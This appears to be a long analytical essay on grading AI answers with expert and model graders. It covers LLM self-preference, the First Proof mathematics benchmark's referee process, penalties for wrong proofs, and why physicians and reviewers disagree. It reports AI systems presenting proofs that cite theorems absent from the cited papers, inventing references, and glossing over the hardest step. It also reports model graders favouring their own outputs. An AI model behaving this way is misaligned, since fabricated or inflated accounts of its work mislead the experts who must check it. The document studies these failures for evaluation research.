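None of these studies randomly assigned the same AI answers to authors and non-authors. The shadow evaluations used only authors, and the conference studies did not involve AI answers. Nobody can randomise who did a piece of research, but a trial could come close. Each specialist in a group would contribute a question from their own unpublished work. An AI would answer all the questions, and each answer would be graded by the question's author and one other group member, chosen at random. If everyone grades one answer as author and one as outsider, differences in leniency between graders cancel out.

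Such a trial need not be enormous. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average shift of *δ* points at the usual 5 percent significance level, it would need roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

questions, where *σ*² is the variance of the unexplained part of a score. Goldberg and colleagues' estimates imply a *σ*² of about 0.85 on their seven-point scale. If AI answers are about as hard to grade consistently as reviews, a shift of half a point would take around 55 specialists. An average of zero would not settle the matter, however, since harshness towards rival methods could cancel out generosity towards familiar ones. The researchers would have to record which answers used the author's method or cited the author's work.

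### Models that grade themselves

The machine counterpart of ownership bias is self-preference, a model grader's tendency to score its own output higher than the quality warrants. Researchers had already noticed it in GPT-4 and some smaller models. Panickssery and colleagues looked for a cause in their 2024 paper, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They showed models, all long since superseded, pairs of unlabelled news summaries and asked which summary was better and, in a separate task, which one the model had written. The models could recognise their own summaries to some extent, and they tended to prefer them.

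Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better or worse at recognising their own work. The better a model recognised its own work, the more it preferred it, and models trained on unrelated tasks such as counting vowels followed the same trend. In another test, they labelled the summaries by author and sometimes swapped the labels. With the labels swapped, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary labelled as their own on one of the two news collections, even though the other model or a person had written it. This is good evidence that a belief about authorship can change a grade, but weaker evidence that such a belief affects grades when there are no labels.

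A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post about the study suggests a simpler explanation. A grader may work out its own answer to the question and compare. Two copies of one model tend to give the same answer, so the copy's work looks right even if the grader doesn't recognise it. The commenter notes that the same would happen with one person on two occasions. An originating author could therefore favour answers like their own without vanity, though this does not easily explain the results with swapped labels.

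More recent models still tend to rate their own answers higher than their peers do. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, write 420 questions, answer them all, and score their own and one another's answers from 1 to 10. With names hidden and the order shuffled, most models scored their own answers higher than their peers did, but several scored them the same or lower. Revealing the names raised some models' scores and lowered others'.

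The gap between self-scores and peer scores can reflect leniency as well as favouritism. A model that gives every answer a 9 where its peers would give an 8 will appear to favour itself by a point, even though it treats all answers alike. Margalit and colleagues say that their measure cannot separate severity from self-recognition or a preference for a familiar style. They also compared scores with known accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Peer scores correlated with accuracy at 0.904 and self-scores at 0.538. Self-preference may explain some of that difference, but so may averaging, because each peer score combines the scores of 11 judges and each self-score comes from one.

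A model may also rate its own work highly because the work is good. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) compared the feedback that OpenAI's o1 and nine teaching assistants gave on programming students' answers. Three researchers found o1's feedback better on average, so a grader could reasonably prefer it. But the model grader rated o1's feedback even higher than the researchers did. A high self-score can reflect both real quality and self-preference, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

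One could separate the explanations by starting with equally correct answers, to minimize differences in real quality. A second model would then rewrite the grader's own answers in a different style, and other models' answers in the grader's style, without changing the content. If the grader's preference follows the style, the likely cause is familiarity or mistaken recognition, but if it follows the content, the grader is more likely to be checking answers against its own.

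### What can be done about it

Blinding is the easiest remedy. First Proof's organisers gave each AI system's solutions a random animal name, so referees could not favour one company or university over another. The referees still knew that an AI had written every solution. To hide this, the organisers would have had to mix in human solutions, and even then the style might have revealed which ones were the AI's. Blinding also cannot stop an author from recognising their own labels in a proof.

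A second option is to let the author explain the question and have somebody else grade. This loses some of the author's knowledge and may not remove the author's influence. First Proof asked problem contributors to suggest the referees, which makes sense in small fields but could favour people who share the contributor's tastes. It may be easier to separate the issues being judged than to separate the author from the grader. First Proof's rule on citations let an offended referee complain about credit in full without affecting the verdict on the mathematics.

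Adding a non-author grader makes a disagreement visible, but it does not show whether the author is biased or noticed something the other grader missed. Non-authors can have a stake too. The reviewers in Stelmakh and colleagues' study had not written the submissions they scored, yet a citation of their own work still seemed to sway them. At the economics conference, 58 percent of submissions had at least one reviewer whose work they cited. The organisers had sought such reviewers because a citation is also a sign of expertise. Excluding everyone with a stake would therefore remove many of the people best able to judge. Self-grading is easier to exclude when the graders are models. Margalit and colleagues leave self-scores out of the ranking, although a grader may still favour a closely related model that writes in the same way.

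First Proof also published its referee reports, so outsiders can see the complaint about the missing citation and decide whether it was fair. Publication works less well when few readers are qualified to check a report, and it exposes only the bias that appears in what the referee wrote. An author who takes off half a point because a proof feels unfamiliar may not mention the reason, or even notice it.

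## What do independent specialists add, and what do they cost?

First Proof, the benchmark of unpublished mathematics, started without graders. In February 2026 its organisers posted ten problems, let anyone try them with AI for a week, and then released the authors' solutions. Mathematicians discussed the results informally, but according to Harvard FAS, some AI solutions were nearly impossible to vet. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. For the second batch, in June, the organisers recruited 30 independent specialists as referees and published their reports.

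### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

Each problem's author supplied a proof of at most eight pages and suggested mathematicians who could judge other attempts. One expert, also suggested by the author, checked the author's proof. The organisers needed several rounds of invitations to recruit three referees for each of the ten problems.

Four AI systems then had 24 hours to attempt all the problems. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses built by university teams. A harness is a program that calls a model many times and checks its work. A server fault left one harness, ProofCouncil, without an answer to Problem 6, so there were 39 solutions in total.

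The referees met at Harvard for two days. Two or three of them read each solution, depending on how intricate the editors thought it was. They could ask one another to clarify the mathematics, but each had to make their own judgement. The editors then read the reports and issued a single verdict per solution:

| Category | Meaning | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any disagreement is about style | 5 |
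| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | The strategy may work, but carrying it out needs significant repair | 3 |
| Reject | The strategy is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

The top two categories count as a pass. Some referees were unsure how bad an error had to be to fail a proof, so Abouzaid and colleagues asked them to imagine that a mathematician who knows the area had fixed it. The revisions are minor if the referee would be confident enough in the fix not to check it, and major if the referee would want to read the new version.

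ChatGPT's solution to Problem 2 passed despite crediting a construction to the wrong paper, which is easy to fix. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 10, on von Neumann algebras, failed. Its approach was sound, but one referee thought an expert would need between two days and a week to repair the solution.

Referees can apply this test more easily than an instruction to weigh how serious an error is, because they only have to predict what they would do. But the answer depends on the referee, since someone who knows the area well will trust a fix that a newcomer would want to see.

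Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil passed six, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a UCLA harness passed five each, and a Princeton harness passed one. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) also reports six for ProofCouncil. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports six or seven and attributes the uncertainty to a "somewhat murky" threshold. Some of the uncertainty may instead come from the lost answer to Problem 6, which Abouzaid and colleagues think ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved.

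The editors' summaries describe few open disagreements. One referee called ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 1 essentially flawless, while the other asked for minor revisions because some statements were hard to understand. On Problem 8, about matroids, the referees debated whether ProofCouncil's solution needed major revisions or should be rejected. The solution relied on a claim supposedly in the literature, but one of the papers it cited proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time working out how one might prove it, but the editors rejected the solution.

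Neither disagreement changed the number of passes, because the referees were choosing between two passing grades on Problem 1 and two failing grades on Problem 8. The organisers had defined the boundary between passing and failing most precisely, which probably helped. Letting the referees talk to each other may also have helped, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

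### What a specialist notices

Problem 3 is about coins that each land heads with probability *p* and have weights that add up to 1. The task is to find every *p* for which, whatever the weights, the coins that land heads have a total weight of at least *p* with probability at least *p*. The authors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, say one might suspect this holds for every *p* up to 1/3, but they proved it only up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They think proving the full range may be as hard as settling a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years.

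ChatGPT claimed that its solution covered the full range. The solution depended on two lemmas that ChatGPT attributed to published work, but the referees found neither in the sources. A slightly weaker form of one lemma would imply a version of another open conjecture. The referees recommended rejection.

ProofCouncil's solution contained a much more limited claim. It proved the statement for *p* = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for a family of fractions of the form 2/*k*. It also showed that the statement fails everywhere between 1/3 and 1 except at 1/2. All three referees recommended minor revisions and judged the mathematics novel.

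A grader who looked only at the final answers would probably have preferred ChatGPT's, because it is more complete and may even be true. The specialists knew that a complete proof would have been a major breakthrough, so they had good reason to check the lemmas closely.

Problem 5 asks whether a certain heat equation with random noise can have more than one long-run equilibrium. Only ProofCouncil solved it, using a different approach from the authors' and proving a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless. These specialists therefore recognised good work that took an unfamiliar approach, an ability the shadow evaluations could not test.

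ChatGPT also claimed a complete proof of Problem 5. It cited a known result as holding everywhere, but the result holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions on a negligible set. Those exceptions were the whole difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate.

Other errors were cruder. On Problem 4, ChatGPT deduced the desired result almost immediately from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, the problem's author. All three referees noticed that Guth's paper contains no such theorem.

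Abouzaid and colleagues saw in the reports that the AI solutions tended to work through routine steps in detail and then pass quickly over the hardest one, perhaps by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that does not contain the result. Length and polish are therefore poor guides to whether such a proof is correct. A reader who can follow each line but does not know which step should be hard may see only careful work and miss the gap.

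### Penalising wrong proofs

In June, systems faced no penalty for submitting a bad proof. Twenty-two of the 39 solutions failed, and each of those took up the time of at least two experts. Some, such as ProofCouncil's partial solution to Problem 4, were presented as incomplete but received the same verdict as ChatGPT's invented theorem.

The organisers changed this for the third batch, in October 2026. Thirty reviewers met for two days at Carnegie Mellon University to grade the work of five systems on ten new problems, with proofs of up to 12 pages. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring. Two or three referees scored each submission's correctness from −1 to 1, and an average of at least 0.5 counted as correct. A system that declined a problem got zero for it.

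To see what the penalty changes, suppose that a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1. If a system's proof is correct with probability *p*, its expected score for submitting is

$$p \times 1 + (1 - p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

This is above zero only if *p* is more than 1/2, so to maximize its total, a system should withhold any proof it rates as more likely wrong than right. Halving the penalty would lower the threshold to 1/3. With no penalty, as in June, submitting can only raise the total. If June's passes had earned 1 and its failures −1, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro would have scored zero, the same as a system that submitted nothing.

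Siege, a harness from Anthropic, declined to submit anything for five of the ten problems, which would have spared the referees between 10 and 15 reports. But when systems decline, some partial results may never reach an expert. A referee found some of the author's ideas in ProofCouncil's failed attempt at Problem 4, which a system might not have submitted if there had been a penalty.

The incentive also depends on which number developers care about. First Proof (2026) led its announcement with the count of correct answers. ProofCouncil solved nine problems, up from seven in June by First Proof's count, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Siege and a harness called MerLean solved seven between them, and Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none. Neither a wrong proof nor a declined problem adds to this count, so a developer who wants a high count still has reason to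 submit an answer to every problem.

Averaging can also hide whether referees disagreed about a proof or the system declined to give one. If one referee gives a proof 1 and another gives it −1, the average is 0, which is also the score for declining.

In October, the organisers also had referees score correctness, exposition and attribution separately, as First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) explains. This change is easier to approve of, because in June "minor revisions" could mean either a small mathematical error or a correct proof with very poor citations. Seven of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions were correct, but only four of the ten had adequate citations. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for exposition.

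### How experts check an answer

The First Proof reports record what referees found but little about how they looked for it. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) describes how ten scientists evaluated AI answers. The scientists were recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center and had between 10 and 45 years of research experience. Each chose three of their own papers and wrote twelve questions about them. An AI system answered from the text of the papers, and in a two-hour session the scientist read the answers for the first time while thinking aloud.

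These scientists were originating authors, since they had written both the questions and the papers. An independent specialist would lack that advantage and could easily miss whatever they missed. The system ran on Mixtral, a small and now very old model, so its error rate is of little interest today, but the study can still show which errors experts catch.

Much of the checking began with how the scientists wrote their questions. One made part of a question easy and part of it very hard, and another wrote deliberately misleading questions to test the system. The scientists then compared the answers with what they knew the papers contained. One was told that a paper did not give specific numerical results, and replied that they were in a table on page 8. Another said that nothing in his answer was wrong, "But it's not the question that was asked." He had asked how diffractive optics are made,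 and the answer covered their properties and uses.

In the second half of each session, the scientists went through the answers again with a checklist of possible faults. Several of them revised their first judgements:

| Fault in the answers | Scientists who noticed it unaided | More who noticed it with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterprets the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Broadly right but wrong on details | 8 | 2 |
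| Misses the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Invents citation details | 1 | 8 |

The scientists were very good at noticing when an answer had misunderstood their work, but very bad at noticing fabricated references. The one who caught a fabrication unaided did so because the system had got his name wrong. Experts apparently read for substance and take clerical details on trust unless asked to check them. First Proof's organisers asked their referees to comment on citations, which may be partly why the referees found so many bad ones.

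Martin-Boyle and colleagues also compared experts with a non-expert. In an earlier phase, two scientists on the team and the system's developer separately labelled the errors in 68 answers. Of the 49 different labels they used, 20 were used by both sides, 15 only by the scientists and 14 only by the developer. In one answer, about tests of a microphone array, the developer noticed that details were missing but could not have known how much they mattered. The scientist saw that the answer had left out the main test, which came first and had taught the team most of what it later used to improve the array.

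### Finding the right specialist

A mathematician from the wrong field may be in much the same position as that developer. Princeton's solution to Problem 10 used a made-up definition of a property called proper proximality, and cited in support a paper published before the property had been defined as generally as the problem required. A referee noticed this, but only someone close to the subject would know when that definition appeared.

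Referees from the right subfield can know things the author does not mention. Finding the example for Problem 1, in computability theory, took several days by its authors' account. A referee pointed out that an expert who knew certain papers by Turetsky and others could have solved the problem in a few hours. That information affects how impressive the AI solutions are, and an author who had worked hard on the problem might not volunteer it.

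A poorly matched referee may fail a sound proof because they do not trust a fix that an insider would find obvious, or pass a bad one because a citation looks plausible. Some questions have no single right specialist. Jonathan Mattingly, who co-wrote Problem 5, wrote that the proof needed "the right mix of people", because some had the main idea and others knew how to prove the estimates behind it. A referee with only one of these skills would have to take part of the proof on faith. When a question crosses fields like this, it makes sense to choose referees who together cover its different parts, even if none of them can judge the whole.

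Authors could suggest the referees, which gave them more influence than the word "independent" implies. Their quick opinions on the AI solutions also helped the editors decide how many referees each solution needed, and on Problem 2 one referee was apparently the author himself. Having the editors pick at least one referee from outside the author's list would be a modest improvement, even at some loss of expertise. Comparing that referee's grades with the others' would give some idea of whether the nominations matter.

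Only one referee checked the author's own proof, while two or three checked each AI solution. This is less worrying than it would be in Humanity's Last Exam, because First Proof's referees judged whether a proof worked, not whether it matched the author's. If an author's proof was wrong and an AI correctly refuted it, the referees would at least have considered the AI's argument.

### Hours and dollars

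If a working day is eight hours, First Proof's referees spent about 480 hours together in each batch. The October figure below assumes that only Siege declined any problems:

| Task | Graders' time | Answers | Expert hours per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about scientists' own papers | 10 people, 2 hours each | 120 | 0.17 |
| First Proof, June | 30 people, 2 days each | 39 | 12 |
| First Proof, October | 30 people, 2 days each | 45 | 11 |

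*PaperBench* also estimated twelve hours for grading one attempt to replicate a machine-learning paper. First Proof divided its twelve hours among two or three referees, so each report took roughly half a working day. Each referee read several solutions to the same problem, which must have saved some effort, because a referee who knows where the difficulty lies can look for it straight away in the next solution.

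Half a day is still not long to check a research proof. Scientific American notes that peer review of a typical proof takes half a year or more. Much of that time is presumably spent waiting, so the comparison exaggerates how rushed the referees were, but their reports do contain signs of strain. One referee found UCLA's solution to Problem 6 technically flawless but warned that its arguments were so tangled that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line". A verdict of "essentially flawless" therefore means two or three experts found no error in the time they had. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called grading AI solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task".

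First Proof paid its referees what it describes as modest research funding. At $100 an hour, the rate the *PaperBench* team assumed, the October grading would have cost about $1,070 per answer. GPT-6 Astra produced its answers for $3.60 each, so checking an answer would have cost about 300 times as much as generating it. The same calculation for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June gives a ratio of about 100; the ratio rose because answers became cheaper while experts did not. These figures leave out the editors' work, the travel, and the rounds of invitations needed to find 30 willing people.

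Part of the money came from unrestricted donations by Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models were being tested. The organisers spent such donations on creating the problems and assessing the solutions. Blind grading would have made it hard for the referees to favour a donor.

More money would not produce many more referees. Grading 10,000 proofs with the same care would take one person more than 50 years of full-time work, and only the few people who understand each subject could do it. A proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, could do the line-by-line checking for them. But as Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research*, such a check establishes only that the formal statement follows from the stated assumptions. Somebody still has to confirm that the statement is the one the author meant and that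 the result is new. On Problem 3, a proof assistant would have rejected ChatGPT's proof until somebody supplied the missing lemmas, and it could not have shown that ProofCouncil's partial answer was good enough to pass.

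## Why do qualified experts disagree?

First Proof's referees rarely disagreed about whether a proof passed, but they could talk to one another and had a precise test to apply. Experts who grade alone, by looser standards, disagree much more. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), three clinical experts judged AI answers against lists of criteria. Any two of them agreed about 78 percent of the time on two of the qualities and 69 percent on a third.

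The remedy for a disagreement between experts depends on its cause, which the rate of disagreement doesn't show. If a grader misread a dose, a second look will help. If the question left out the patient's age, somebody has to rewrite it. If no trial has compared two treatments, more careful grading won't settle which is better.

### Five sources of disagreement

| Source | Pattern in the grades | What would reduce it |
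|---|---|---|
| Slips, such as misreading a dose | Scattered across questions and graders; the same grader may change the verdict on a second look | Checklists, a second look, averaging over several graders |
| Differing strictness | One grader marks lower nearly everywhere, so disagreements run in one direction | Practice on shared examples, or a correction for each grader's average |
| Differing weights on what matters | A grader steadily favours one kind of answer, such as the more cautious one | Scoring each quality separately, or agreeing on weights in advance |
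| An under-specified question or criterion | Splits pile up on particular items, whoever grades them, and shrink when someone adds the missing detail | Rewriting the item |
| Real uncertainty in the field | Splits pile up on particular items and remain when the graders have the same facts and have talked | New research |

Strictness is the easiest of these to recognise. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), a second coder re-coded 43 days of AI responses, disagreed with the original verdicts nine times, and was stricter every time. If each disagreement had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all nine going the same way would have been 2 × (1/2)⁹, or about 0.4 percent.

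The other sources of disagreement are harder to tell apart, because a single disagreement can have more than one source. For *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists separately labelled 50 treatment recommendations for lung cancer as supported, partially supported, unsupported or impossible to judge without more information. They agreed on 34, for a kappa of 0.553. They almost never disagreed about recommendations that were plainly wrong. In seven of the 16 disagreements, the record lacked facts such as the patient's general fitness or earlier treatment. One oncologist followed the written definition, which required those facts, and the other accepted the genetic evidence as enough.

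Three more splits concerned crizotinib, which regulators have approved for a rare type of lung tumour but which may not be the best treatment for it. The label depended on whether the oncologist gave more weight to approval or to the best available treatment. The disagreement could be attributed to these different weights or to the word "supported", which covers both meanings. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where there is too little context to tell what someone meant, from vagueness, where a concept is poorly defined. "Supported" is vague in this sense. Asking separately whether regulators have approved the drug and whether a better one exists would probably have removed the disagreement without changing either oncologist's priorities.

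### What divides physicians in HealthBench

HealthBench is an OpenAI benchmark of health conversations that scores AI answers by adding up weighted criteria written by physicians. Its developers also had physicians check criteria one at a time, by reading a conversation and an AI answer and marking whether the answer met the criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer judged on one criterion.

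The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases. The rate was lowest for cases about hedging (how the AI handles uncertainty), at 19.2 percent, and highest for cases about context seeking (whether the AI asks for information it needs), at 30.0 percent.

Borgohain and Mariathas counted "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0 and estimated where the variance in these numbers came from:

| Source of variance | Share |
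|---|---|
| Which physician graded | 2.4% |
| Which of the 34 criteria applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

Differences in overall strictness explain very little of the disagreement. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Grading within one's own specialty made no detectable difference either, but Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they had graded, so this test was weak.

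The remaining 81.8 percent is easy to misread. Borgohain and Mariathas treat it as noise in how physicians judge particular cases, but their statistical model has no term for the case itself. If one answer clearly meets a criterion and another clearly fails it, the difference between them ends up in the remainder even though every grader agrees. Their figures allow a rough correction. Two graders who give a case a 1 and a 0 produce a variance of 0.5 within that case, and two who agree produce none. The total variance is 0.181, so the share that comes from disagreement is about

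$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.225}{0.181} \approx 0.62$$

Strictness accounts for 2.4 points of this 62 percent, leaving about 60 points of disagreement. The other 22 or so points are differences between answers that the graders saw the same way.

Borgohain and Mariathas tried many explanations for the disagreement, mostly without success. Differences between criteria explained only 4 to 7 percent of the variation in whether physicians split. No two of 26 medical specialties differed reliably. A program using numerical summaries of the full text predicted splits no better than chance. Physicians did agree more on clearly good or bad answers than on middling ones, but partly because the same verdicts determined which answers counted as middling.

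Missing context had a much clearer effect. For 8,526 of the cases, physicians had reached a separate consensus about what kind of uncertainty the conversation contained:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only the kind medicine cannot yet resolve | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Some that more information or clearer wording would resolve | 3,420 | 28.0% |

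Resolvable uncertainty multiplied the odds of a split by 2.55. These categories explain only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, so Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that most of it would remain even with better questions. Reducing resolvable uncertainty could still be worthwhile. If clearer conversations lowered the split rate in these cases from 28.0 to 13.2 percent, about 500 of the physicians' roughly 1,640 splits would disappear, nearly a third. This estimate may be too optimistic, because conversations with missing facts may also have criteria that are harder to judge, and the comparison does not adjust for that.

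Surprisingly, real medical uncertainty made no difference. The average split rate across the three rows is 19.2 percent, the same as for hedging, so these rows probably cover the hedging cases. Two physicians who disagree about the best treatment can still agree that an answer should admit the evidence is limited. They might well disagree if they had to judge whether the answer recommended the right treatment. The result is weak evidence that uncertainty in the field doesn't generally increase disagreement.

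No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody can say how many of the disagreements were slips. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline category, only 53 percent of the time. They suggest that such inconsistency might account for 20 to 40 percent of the remainder, but this is a guess based on a very different task. They recommend showing physicians the same case in two sessions to find out.

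### Junior and senior physicians

Differences in strictness might matter more between groups of graders than within one, for instance if senior doctors expect more. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had two groups of Chinese physicians grade the same answers from 11 models to 250 clinical cases, with 30 criteria per case. In one group, 80 of the 90 physicians were residents, who are still training in their specialty. The 45 members of the other group were all attending physicians or more senior.

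On 82,500 matched decisions, the mostly junior group marked 51.0 percent of criteria as met and the senior group 54.3 percent. Macro-F1 between the groups averaged 0.772 across the models, which, with verdicts this evenly balanced, corresponds to disagreement on about 23 percent of decisions. The disagreement ran both ways, with only the seniors marking the criterion as met in about 13 percent of decisions and only the juniors in about 10 percent. If the juniors had simply been a little stricter, the groups would have disagreed on only 3.3 percent. Zheng and colleagues do not report how often two senior physicians agree with each other, so it is unclear whether experience makes graders more consistent.

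One of the worst splits concerned a patient with long-standing diabetes who had chest tightness, near-fainting and a blood pressure of 160/98. Claude Opus 4.6's answer covered the likely causes and the warning signs, but the macro-F1 between the two groups' verdicts on it was only 0.253. Random marking would give about 0.5. A value as low as 0.25 could arise if one grader passed all 30 criteria and the other passed ten. Many of the disputed criteria required specifics, such as a threshold for calling an ambulance or a warning not to adjust one's own medication. The answer gave general advice, and the physicians differed over whether that was enough.

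A sentence in the instructions on whether implied advice counts would probably have settled many of these splits, none of which was about medicine. An answer from Grok 4.1 Fast reached 0.921 on the same case.

Across all cases, agreement ranged from 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2's answers to 0.706 for Kimi K2.5's. Zheng and colleagues link the low figures to answers that leave important decisions implicit. That fits their examples, but the models also had different graders, so some of the gap may come from the graders.

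### Two committees for the same paper

The best-known measurements of expert disagreement in research come from the NeurIPS conference. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report the results:

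| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if committees accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

The last row caused the most alarm. It is compatible with the modest rates above it because both committees rejected most papers, and those rejections count as agreement. The conference grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, but its decisions did not become noticeably less consistent.

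The 2021 NeurIPS figures are almost the same as HealthBench's. HealthBench physicians marked 23 percent of criteria as not met and disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases, compared with the 35.4 percent expected if they had given random verdicts at the same rate. Kappa is roughly 0.35 in both settings. But a NeurIPS decision reflects at least three reviewers and a discussion, while a HealthBench verdict comes from one physician, so individual physicians were presumably more consistent than individual reviewers.

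Cortes and Lawrence also split the variance in reviewers' scores into three parts, using the model that Goldberg and colleagues later applied to ratings of reviews. The variance was 1.28 for quality that reviewers of the same paper agree on, 0.24 for differences in strictness, and 1.27 for everything else. They describe this last part as subjective opinion, and therefore say that half of a typical score, once corrected for strictness, is subjective. Other reviewers do not share this part, but it includes mistakes, such as overlooking an error in a proof, as well as differences of opinion.

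The 2021 chairs asked senior committee members about the 203 papers on which the committees had disagreed, and got replies for 99. In 48 percent of replies, the respondent called the paper borderline and saw no real dispute. In 45 percent, the respondent thought their own committee had been right, and in only 7 percent the other committee. Some comments described real disputes about a paper's value. Others described a serious flaw that only one committee had found, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work.

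For 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions, each unanimously. Discussion may have produced some of that unanimity, so it makes sense to collect each expert's verdict before they confer, even if the discussion then improves the verdicts.

Experts in both fields seem better at recognising bad work than at ranking good work. Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between review scores and citations seven years later for papers accepted in 2014, but they did find one for rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but the oncologists showed a similar pattern when they agreed on which recommendations were plainly wrong.

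### What more graders can fix

How much it helps to average over several graders depends on the reliability *r* of one grader, meaning the share of variance in the scores that reflects real differences between the things graded. The average of *k* graders has a reliability of

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) describes 15 experts who rated simulated counselling conversations between AI systems on five scales. On four of the scales, a single expert's reliability was poor, between 0.20 and 0.26. Averaging the ratings of 15 experts would raise a reliability of 0.20 to an estimated 0.79, but only eight to ten experts rated each conversation, so about 0.69 is more realistic.

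On the fifth scale, the reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.03, and the estimated reliability of all 15 experts' combined ratings was only 0.30. Reaching 0.8 would take about 130 experts, so it would be cheaper to find out what is wrong with the scale.

Averaging also gives every grader an equal say, which is wasteful if some are much better than others. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) proposed a way to estimate how often each observer errs, even when nobody knows the true answer. They had doctors' patient records in mind, but the method works for any categories.

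Each grader has a table of error rates, which gives the probability of each verdict for each true label. Suppose that three graders have these tables and that half of all answers are good:

| | Passes a good answer | Passes a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Grader B | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Grader C | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A fails an answer, while B and C pass it. A majority vote would pass it. In Dawid and Skene's model, one multiplies the probabilities of the three verdicts under each possible truth:

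$$\text{good: } 0.5 \times 0.05 \times 0.70 \times 0.70 = 0.012$$

$$\text{bad: } 0.5 \times 0.95 \times 0.30 \times 0.30 = 0.043$$

The probability that the answer is bad is 0.043/(0.012 + 0.043), or about 78 percent. One reliable grader has outweighed two mediocre ones.

In practice the error tables are unknown, so the algorithm has to estimate them together with the labels. According to the data-labelling company Toloka's documentation, it alternates between using the verdicts and current error tables to estimate how likely each label is, and using those labels to re-estimate the tables. A simple majority vote can supply the starting labels.

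It may seem impossible to learn who is reliable without an answer key, but the information is in the pattern of agreement. If graders err independently and are equally accurate on good and bad answers, the agreement rate *a* between two graders with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ satisfies

$$2a - 1 = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1)$$

In the example, A agrees with B and with C on 68 percent of answers, while B and C agree with each other on only 58 percent. Putting these rates into the formula gives

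$$(2p_A - 1)^2 = \frac{0.36 \times 0.36}{0.16} = 0.81$$

so A's accuracy must be 0.95, assuming that the graders do better than chance. A stands out because B and C each agree more with A than with each other.

The weakness of this method is that it assumes graders make errors independently. Suppose that B and C trained at the same hospital and picked up the same misconceptions. Each is still right 70 percent of the time, but they now agree with each other on 90 percent of answers. The same calculation then estimates A's accuracy at 0.70 and B's and C's at 0.95 each. It rates the good grader below the bad ones, and when B and C agree against A, it assigns a high probability to their answer. Model graders with similar training, such as Afrasyab's four, are an obvious concern.

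Graders can also err together because an item is hard. Dawid and Skene's model does not account for this, since it lets errors depend on the grader and the true label but not on the item. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models agreed much less with another human coder, and also with one another, on texts that divided human coders.

With little data, the estimates can become extreme. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* warns that the standard algorithm often returns error probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, as it did in Dawid and Skene's own examples. A grader with an estimated error rate of zero overrides the graders who disagree, however many there are. A Bayesian version of the model avoids this by assuming from the start that no grader is perfect.

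### When there is no single right grade

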